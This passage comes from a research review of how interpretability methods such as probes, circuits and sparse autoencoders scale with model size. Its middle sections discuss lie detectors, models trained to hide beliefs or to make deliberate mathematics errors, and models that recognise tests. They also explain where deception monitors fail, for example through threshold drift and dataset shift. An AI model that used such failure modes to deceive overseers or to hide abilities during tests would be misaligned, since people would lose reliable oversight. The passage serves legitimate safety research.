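Wu and Wei tested the laws as forecasts by fitting them to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicting the error for the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Predictions from a straight line through the two largest models in the fit were within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

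Most of the errors being predicted were below 0.1, so predicting them to within 0.02 is less impressive than it sounds. Models of neighbouring sizes also have similar errors, so the next model's error can be forecast by assuming it will equal the last one's. This assumption typically missed by 26% of the true error, compared with 19% for the law. The law has a bigger advantage across larger gaps in size. When fitted to Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights, it was within 0.02 for 68% of predictions about the models with 32 and 72 billion, compared with 23% for the assumption of no change.

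Predictions were worse when labels were scarce. Across whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02. This figure is more relevant for a team that has a few hundred examples of a new type of harm.

The laws were better at predicting which of two kinds of probe would work better. A linear probe on the last token outperforms the multi-layer probe when labels are few, but the multi-layer probe overtakes it as labels are added. For truth judgement in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, laws fitted to smaller models predicted that the two would perform equally well at 9,300 labels, and the actual number was 9,100.

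All of these fits use base models, whereas companies mostly deploy chat models. When Wu and Wei applied the laws for base models to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the laws overestimated the linear probe's error in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average. Refitting on the smaller chat models removed most of this overestimate. Training matters as well as size. In OLMo-3-7B, the error fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model, although the number of weights never changed.

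### What the labels describe

These laws concern the text that a model reads, not the mistakes it will make. In the truth task, the label records whether a statement written by someone else is false. Even in the sycophancy task, the researchers wrote the assistant's reply, which is the same whether the user's claim is true or false. A probe that detects a false claim followed by "Yes, that's right" has therefore not predicted that the model would give that reply.

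The laws may well not apply to a model's own errors. Whether Darnell served in the Army is the same question for every model, and larger models presumably know more such facts. But even a large model's wrong answers tend to concern things it has not learned. In experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a linear probe for failure became less accurate as gpt-oss reasoned for longer and answered more questions correctly.

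The sycophancy results do not rule out greater knowledge as the explanation for the trend. Wu and Wei kept only facts that a chat model with half a billion weights had judged correctly, and in Qwen2.5 the error still fell faster than on the truth task, by a factor of 0.75 per doubling. However, only about one in eight of the truth pairs passed this filter, while random guessing would pass one in four, so many of the small model's correct judgments may have been luck.

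The tests also involve little distribution shift. For truth and sycophancy, Wu and Wei tested the probes on types of fact that were absent from the training data, such as whom people married. For the other four tasks, the test pairs were new but of the same kind as the training pairs. They never trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, so the laws do not predict how a probe will perform on a different dataset.

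### Lie detectors on 31 models

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute compared lie detectors across a wider range of model sizes, from 2 billion to a trillion weights. They defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They gave 31 open models trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged honesty or lying, for instance through pressure or role-play, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

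Two of the four detectors are probes. The first follows *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) and is named after Apollo Research, the safety organisation where it was developed. It is trained on statements of fact that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive, and it scores a response by averaging over its tokens. For the second, Did-You-Lie, the model is asked afterwards whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is another language model that reads the response and any written reasoning.

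The original result for the Apollo probe needs correcting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores whole responses, but the code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set on whole responses, the probe caught 73.2%.

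Cooney's team report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, meaning those with higher scores on a public index of performance. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71.

That leaves plenty of exceptions. The Apollo probe scored 0.89 on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights but 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison. Within the Gemma 4 family, the two probes even moved in opposite directions:

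| Model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The two columns do not both rise, which suggests that lies do not simply become easier to read as models improve. The general trend is therefore a poor guide to how one probe will do on one new model. Part of the trend for the detector that reads written reasoning may arise because some of the least capable models, Llama 3.3 and the older Gemma models, do not write out their reasoning before they answer. The detector scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on these models.

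### Models trained to lie

A model prompted to lie is following an instruction it has just read. Safety researchers worry about models that would lie because of a hidden goal acquired in training, so Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on model organisms.

Cooney's team was unhappy with the existing models. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the sentence without believing it. It is unclear which happened in the AuditBench models, because their makers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. Most are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not report on itself reliably. When the team asked the ordinary Llama about four of the AuditBench faults, it reported having them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to have them.

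The team therefore trained 13 new models from two Qwen models, each with 27 billion weights. One type believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another type deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English. The researchers counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief.

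They trained new detectors for each of these models on the same material as before. The table gives medians. Its figures for prompted lies come from the corresponding models before the extra training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
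| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detector that reads the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The detector would not help with a model whose written reasoning did not reveal its beliefs.

The Apollo probe still scored most lies higher than most honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because the researchers had set its alarm threshold on ordinary chat, and it didn't suit the new conversations. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks them. An operator with some verified lies from the new model could adjust the threshold, but in practice nobody has those.

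A control experiment suggests that training a model to lie explains the failure of only one of the detectors, the Did-You-Lie probe. The researchers took an ordinary Qwen model and, with no extra training, told it in the system prompt to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted lies, so the extra training probably caused its failure. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already near chance on the prompted lies, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie at all.

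All the models trained to lie were about the same size, so the experiment does not show whether lies would be easier to detect in larger ones. Cooney's team distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors contribute to an audit alongside other evidence, from a strong hope, that the detectors support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach. Even when models were prompted to lie, no detector that left out the reasoning scored above 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models they tested.

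### Moving a detector to other data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) is a study by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, of probes in Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The probes help to train a model. When a probe flags a response as deceptive, an expensive, reliable reviewer assesses it. A cheaper reviewer who is easily fooled assesses the other responses. The model then learns from these assessments which responses to prefer.

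With the probes set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, undetected deceptive responses fell from 34% of the finished model's responses for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. Lie detection itself had little room to improve, since the probe's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the larger models being less deceptive before the final stage of training.

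Changing the probe's training data had a much larger effect than changing the size of the model. When set to catch 90% of deceptive responses, a probe trained and used on the same dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained probes on other collections of true and false statements. On Llama, the false alarm rate rose to 3.7% with one collection and 14% with another. On Qwen, it rose to between 43% and 67%. At those rates, the expensive reviewer has to read about half of the honest responses, so the method saves much less money.

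Who wrote the training examples also mattered. People and other companies' models wrote some of them, and the model itself wrote others. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a probe trained on the first kind and applied to the second flagged more than half of the honest responses from the 8-billion-weight Llama at the highest settings. In the reverse direction, false alarms rose much more at 70 billion weights than at 8 billion, so the larger model was harder to probe in this case.

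A forum post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, shows both trends in small models. On held-out examples from the probe's own dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.863 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 0.908 for 3 billion and 0.936 for 8 billion. The author then trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. Across 30 such tests, the average AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Only 11 of the 30 were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged about 0.41 or less. On the new data, some of these probes tended to give honest examples higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

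### How accuracy can rise while transfer does not

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data. Suppose a model represents whether it is lying and whether the conversation is a role-play along perpendicular directions. In the training data, every lie occurs in a role-play and no honest answer does. If the role-play signal is twice as strong as the lying signal and both have the same amount of random noise, the best probe for these data gives the role-play direction twice as much weight as the lying direction.

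Now suppose that a larger model represents both things more clearly, so that the noise is half as large. If the lying signal has strength 1 and the noise shrinks from 2 to 1, the AUROCs are:

| Test data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in role-plays, honest answers elsewhere, as in training | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| No role-plays at all | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Honest answers in role-plays, lies elsewhere | 0.32 | 0.17 |

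Using a larger model improves the probe a great deal on familiar data but hardly at all on data without role-plays. When the pattern is reversed, the larger model makes the probe worse, because it also represents the misleading cue, role-play, more clearly. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. Training data in which role-play and lying were unrelated would produce a probe that used only the lying direction. In every setting, its AUROC would be 0.64 on the smaller model and 0.76 on the larger one. The original probe scores 0.94 on familiar data, so a developer who compared the two probes only on familiar data would wrongly choose the original.

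Real probes show signs of this problem. Apollo Research found that its probe responded much less to ordinary chat than to honest answers in scenarios about deception, and warned that the probe may partly detect text about deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared 2,000 probes in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* and found that the wording of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the choice of layer.

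*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied deception probes in Gemma 3 models of several sizes, where the probes seemed to get worse as the models grew. The paper attributes this apparent decline to narrow training data. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean examples, but their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the style of the text. After training on examples in a variety of styles, the probes reached about 0.98 on styles that were not in their training data. The larger models therefore still contained the information, but the original probes had learned to rely on the wrong signals.

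The paper also tests two other explanations. The first is that lying might be harder than telling the truth, so the probes could be measuring the model's uncertainty. This is unlikely, because removing the effect of uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. The second is that deception involves more than one direction. A probe restricted to a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more directions recovered the signal.

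*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* similarly found that single-layer probes failed completely on some kinds of deception. In a test of answers under pressure, combining probes from several layers raised the AUROC by 78%, so the single-layer probe scored at most 0.56.

More varied training data do not always improve a probe. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied examples from Natarajan's team and tested it on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model with 27 billion weights, but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for its immediate predecessor. Variety helps when it covers the differences that occur in use, and a developer may not know in advance what those are.

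### Recognising a test

The same caution applies to a scaling result on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to measure this ability in 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They found that it increased with model size along a power law. They suggest using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, since a model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability.

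The measurement alone does not establish the forecast. Wu and Wei found that truth, harm and policy violations also become easier to read in larger models, so the trend may reflect clearer representations in general rather than a growing sensitivity to tests. Test questions also tend to look different from ordinary requests, and a probe could be detecting only the format. Rewriting test questions in the style of real requests, and real requests in the style of test questions, would help to show whether it is.

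A model that represents the difference between a test and real use may still not act on it. Checking whether it does requires a steering experiment, like Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet. If a power law for probe accuracy suggests that a larger model will be able to recognise a test, evaluators have a reason to run such an experiment, but they cannot use the power law to predict the result.

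## Circuits and features in larger models

Probes usually become more accurate on familiar data as models grow, but a probe does not explain what a model computes. Explanations are harder to scale because a larger model has more parts to search, and researchers must then understand those parts well enough to predict what they will do on a new input.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-weight model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to identify the correct answer and output the letter beside it. The version with 70 billion weights chose the right letter 68% of the time on MMLU. A version with 7 billion was right 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, but 32% of the time when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. Only the larger model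 seems able to match answers to letters, so researchers could not have found the circuit for this skill in the smaller one.

The researchers located the relevant parts of Chinchilla, which has more than 5,000 attention heads, by calculating how much each head and MLP added directly to the logit of the correct answer's letter. Just 45 of these components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Copying the activations of all 45 from the model's run on one question into its run on another recovered most of its performance.

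On multiple-choice questions, some attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that where these heads attend depends on only about three dimensions of the activations, though what those dimensions mean was less clear. They guessed that the dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item", in which case the heads should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation made no difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the heads restricted to these dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what the dimensions encode is specific to the usual letters.

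Results were worse for numbered answers. Chinchilla itself did badly on them, and in the cases the researchers inspected, the heads barely attended to the numbers. That is a reasonable diagnosis of the failure, but anyone who had relied on the "place in a list" explanation would have predicted that the heads could handle numbers.

### Carrying a circuit from a small model to a large one

When a large model is difficult to study, researchers could find a circuit in a smaller one and assume that the large model has it too. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found some support for this assumption. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points in training. On indirect object identification (IOI), the models that learned the task used much the same method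 at every size, although the heads that carried it out changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the method stayed the same.

The circuits also grew. The correlation between a model's size and the number of parts in its circuit was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found on their copying task appear to have grown too, even though their share of all connections fell from about 30% in the smallest Pythia model to about 3% in the one with 1.4 billion weights. By the usual way of counting, the number of possible connections rises from about 3,600 to 230,000 between those two models, so the circuits would have grown from roughly 1,100 connections to 6,600. They also matched the full model less closely, as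 the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's roughly doubled.

Two models can have "the same" circuit in several senses. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four small sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in nearly every case, somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models, but their positions varied. A researcher could therefore predict that a larger Pythia model will develop such heads, and roughly when, but not where. Circuits have less in common across model families. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models share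 52% to 82% of their structure.

None of this helps much with predicting failures. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that nearly all their models end up doing equally well, so the larger models had no new errors to explain. Larger models also have mechanisms that small ones lack. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes features in Qwen3 models that represent a word the model has not yet written and influence the words leading up to it. This planning improves with size, but even the model with 14 billion weights rarely plans several tokens ahead.

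In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found mechanisms that became detectable at different model sizes. An agent's memory system typically calls the model three times: to write down facts from a conversation, to manage the stored facts (add, update, delete or leave alone), and to read them when answering. In one example, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking, yet every output looked normal.

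For each operation, Mao and colleagues ablated the circuit's ten main features and measured the change in the probability of the model's chosen token. They compared this with the change from ablating random features in the same layers. The table shows the difference between the two changes.

| Qwen3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
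| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The smallest model had a detectable circuit for deciding what to do with a memory, but none for extracting or using the facts, so someone who studied only that model would have missed those two circuits.

The figures are lower for models with more than 4 billion weights partly because computation in these models is spread across more features. Ablating 100 "write" features instead of ten hardly changed the result for the 4-billion-weight model (0.721), but raised it from 0.224 to 0.358 for the 8-billion-weight model. An explanation of fixed length may therefore cover less of a larger model.

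Mao and colleagues also used the circuits to identify which operation had caused a silent failure. They were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the record of the agent's calls and 67.4% for a probe. The method is useful for diagnosis, though only slightly more accurate than the language model, and it does not predict future failures.

### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

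Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that size is not the main obstacle. An attention head compares a query, which represents what the current token is looking for, with a key for each earlier token, and then copies information, called values, from the tokens that match best. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$:

$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

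where $d$ is the length of each query. In grouped-query attention, heads keep their own queries but share keys and values in groups of $r$. Developers use it because it saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so $r$ is 7.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated sequence (the job of induction heads), and recalling facts that all the models in a family knew. For each task, he ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The fewer heads this took, the more concentrated the circuit.

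| Model | IOI | Repeated sequence | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For Qwen2.5-0.5B on factual recall, the paper's text also gives a figure of eight.) Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer ablations than Pythia-1.4B on all three tasks, which is good evidence that larger models do not always have more diffuse circuits.

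They are much weaker evidence about the cause. Each family has only one type of attention, so for this purpose there are only two cases rather than six. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, training methods and how they divide text into tokens, and Venkatesh worded the factual prompts differently for the two families. He acknowledges that separating these causes would require pairs of models that differ only in their attention.

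The counting method also favours Qwen. Ablating a shared set of values disables every head in the group, and the heads he names suggest that this happened. If so, one ablation removed six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. This could account for the small gap on IOI, but not for the gap between 1 and 93.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both IOI and factual recall. Everything the model computes later depends on that layer, so ablating the head may disrupt the model generally, even if the head does not specifically perform either task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer and found that it did no harm. It would have been better to test whether the first-layer ablation also ruined the model's performance on unrelated text.

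Not every mechanism in the Qwen2.5 family has a single bottleneck. Agarwal and colleagues studied sign errors in the 72-billion-parameter version and found that ablating any one of the responsible layers had little effect. Where a bottleneck does exist, finding it shows how to break the model, but not when the model will fail without intervention.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers can also try to scale the list of features. They judge an SAE partly by its reconstruction error, the squared length of what it misses divided by the squared length of the activation. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, start from a law that Leo Gao and colleagues fitted to one layer of a GPT-4 model. For an SAE with $n$ features, of which about $k$ are active at once, the error is

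$$L(n, k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

More features reduce the first term, but $B(k)$ is a floor that no number of features removes. Suppose that the floor is 0.10, that an SAE with 16,000 features has an error of 0.30, and that $\alpha$ is 0.15:

| Features | Part that more features can remove | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 160,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1.6 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
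| 16 million | 0.07 | 0.17 |

A thousand times as many features would not even halve the error.

Zaher and colleagues fitted the law without its floor to 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of extra features varied between layers, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than depth did. To separate two aspects of shape, they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets. Extra features reduced error more slowly when the data varied in more directions, and more error remained at the largest SAE size when the data lay on a more sharply curved surface. An SAE adds up straight directions, so it can only approximate a curve, as a polygon approximates a circle. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its count of characters in a line as a curve of this kind. The evidence for a floor in the real models is weaker, because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes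 in common and the researchers could estimate a floor at only a few layers.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives an enormous number of very rare features as a second possible reason for the remainder. A larger SAE might find these features, but it might instead use its extra capacity to cover a common curve more finely. Its error would fall steadily in either case, so a smooth scaling law does not show that the SAE is finding anything new. The remainder can also matter to the model's predictions. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction damaged a model's predictions several times as much as a random change of the same size.

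The 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet are not public, so most researchers depend on open releases. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and selected layers of the 27-billion-weight version. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* extends this to every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights, and adds tools for tracing circuits across layers. Google DeepMind (2025) called it the largest open release of its kind by an AI lab, and producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* describes a release for seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

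Coverage is much thinner above that size. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* extends public SAEs to a model with 70 billion weights. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* presents two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight to study the concepts in Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights.

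Researchers can therefore obtain features from very large models. Tracing how features interact takes tools at many layers, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that open work on circuits in models with more than 8 billion weights is still rare. The outlook for better tools is mixed, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

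### Information stored with a word and information produced by a question

Finding information in a larger model does not explain where it came from. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied where spelling information comes from in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They trained probes at two places to read facts such as a word's last letter. One was the word's own tokens, in a sentence that asks nothing about the word, and the other was the end of a prompt that asks for the letter. They subtracted from each probe's accuracy the accuracy one could get from simple facts about the word, such as its length.

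For the last letter, the information stored with the word did not reliably increase with model size (correlation 0.47, p = 0.066), and most of it was already present before the first layer. The information at the point of answering did increase with model size (correlation 0.73, p = 0.002), but only in later layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was 31 percentage points above the baseline at the word and 26 at the point of answering. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, it was 34 points above at the word and 43 at the point of answering.

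Probes cannot show that a model uses the information they find, so the experiment does not establish the obvious interpretation, that larger models store spelling about as well as small ones but use it more. The late signal could be the result of a computation, or it could be the same information in a form that a linear probe can decode more easily.

The study also shows that it is hard to predict larger models' failures from those of small models. Models often answer wrongly even when a probe can read the right answer from their internal states. When the task was to identify a word's last letter, the gap between probe and model accuracy shrank from 42 points in the smallest models to 1 in the largest, but mostly because the probes had reached nearly 100% and could not improve. The gap seemed to grow when the task was to identify which letter comes before another. On counting tasks, which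 the researchers redesigned because many answers could be guessed from a word's length, it stayed at about 10 to 15 points at every model size.

### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, tries to avoid the problem by building the explanation into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. After the transformer's last layer, an extra module divides the activation into a part $k$ made from about 33,000 named concepts, a part $u$ made from concepts that the model learned without names, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The logit of a token $y$ is then an exact sum,

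$$\text{logit}_y = k \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the vector that converts the activation into that token's score. Anyone can read off how much each named concept contributed.

The company trained smaller versions of Steerling-8B over a thousandfold range of computation. Four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased, and Madsen and colleagues used these trends to predict Steerling-8B's scores. One set of predictions used only the amount of computation, and the other used model size and training data separately.

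| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the logit from concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Fit between concepts and their words, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

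Three of the measures were fairly predictable. The overlap was better than the first prediction but about two and a half times as high as the second, though the paper presents it as better than predicted.

The loss of ability appears modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the measures make the model sound easier to understand than it is. The share of 0.876 includes unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that people understand 88% of a prediction. The exact sum covers only what happens after the transformer has finished, so it does not explain why a concept became active. An engineer might learn that "tax law" contributed to a wrong answer without learning which other questions will activate it wrongly. None of the four measures tests whether the explanations predict failures.

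### How far the evidence reaches

The first eight rows of the table below give the largest model on which each kind of explanation has had some success at predicting failures. Success here, by a generous standard, includes circuits that reproduce a model's errors and signals that only tend to precede them. The last three rows cover, for comparison, methods whose studies did not test predictions of failure. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried, but they have no row in the table.

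The largest model of known size with a measured accuracy on untested inputs has 30 billion weights. Kimi K2 Thinking has more than thirty times as many. The developers of the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, have not published their sizes.

| Method | Largest model | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a whole network | Addition model with one layer | Very few | Errors on sums with long carries |
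| Automatic circuit search | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Reproduced 55% of errors on science questions |
| Angles between concepts | Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | Ranked two-hop failures with a PR-AUC of 0.70, against 0.60 by chance |
| Causal variables | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 billion | AUROC of 0.73 for wrong verdicts on code in a new language |
| SAE features in a blind audit | Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | Found one planted fault in 8 of 16 audits; other tools did better |
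| Analysis of attention heads | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unpublished | Predicted that "@@" would disrupt line breaks |
| SAE features after fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Unpublished | A persona feature rose with too little bad data to cause misbehaviour |
| Emotion directions and steering | Claude Mythos Preview | Unpublished | Stronger on average before destructive actions; no error rate |
| Tracing the choice of a letter | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Diagnosis only (Lieberum and colleagues) |
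| Circuits for agent memory | Qwen3 models | Up to 14 billion | Diagnosis only (Mao and colleagues) |
| Built-in concepts | Steerling-8B | 8 billion | No test on failures (Madsen and colleagues) |
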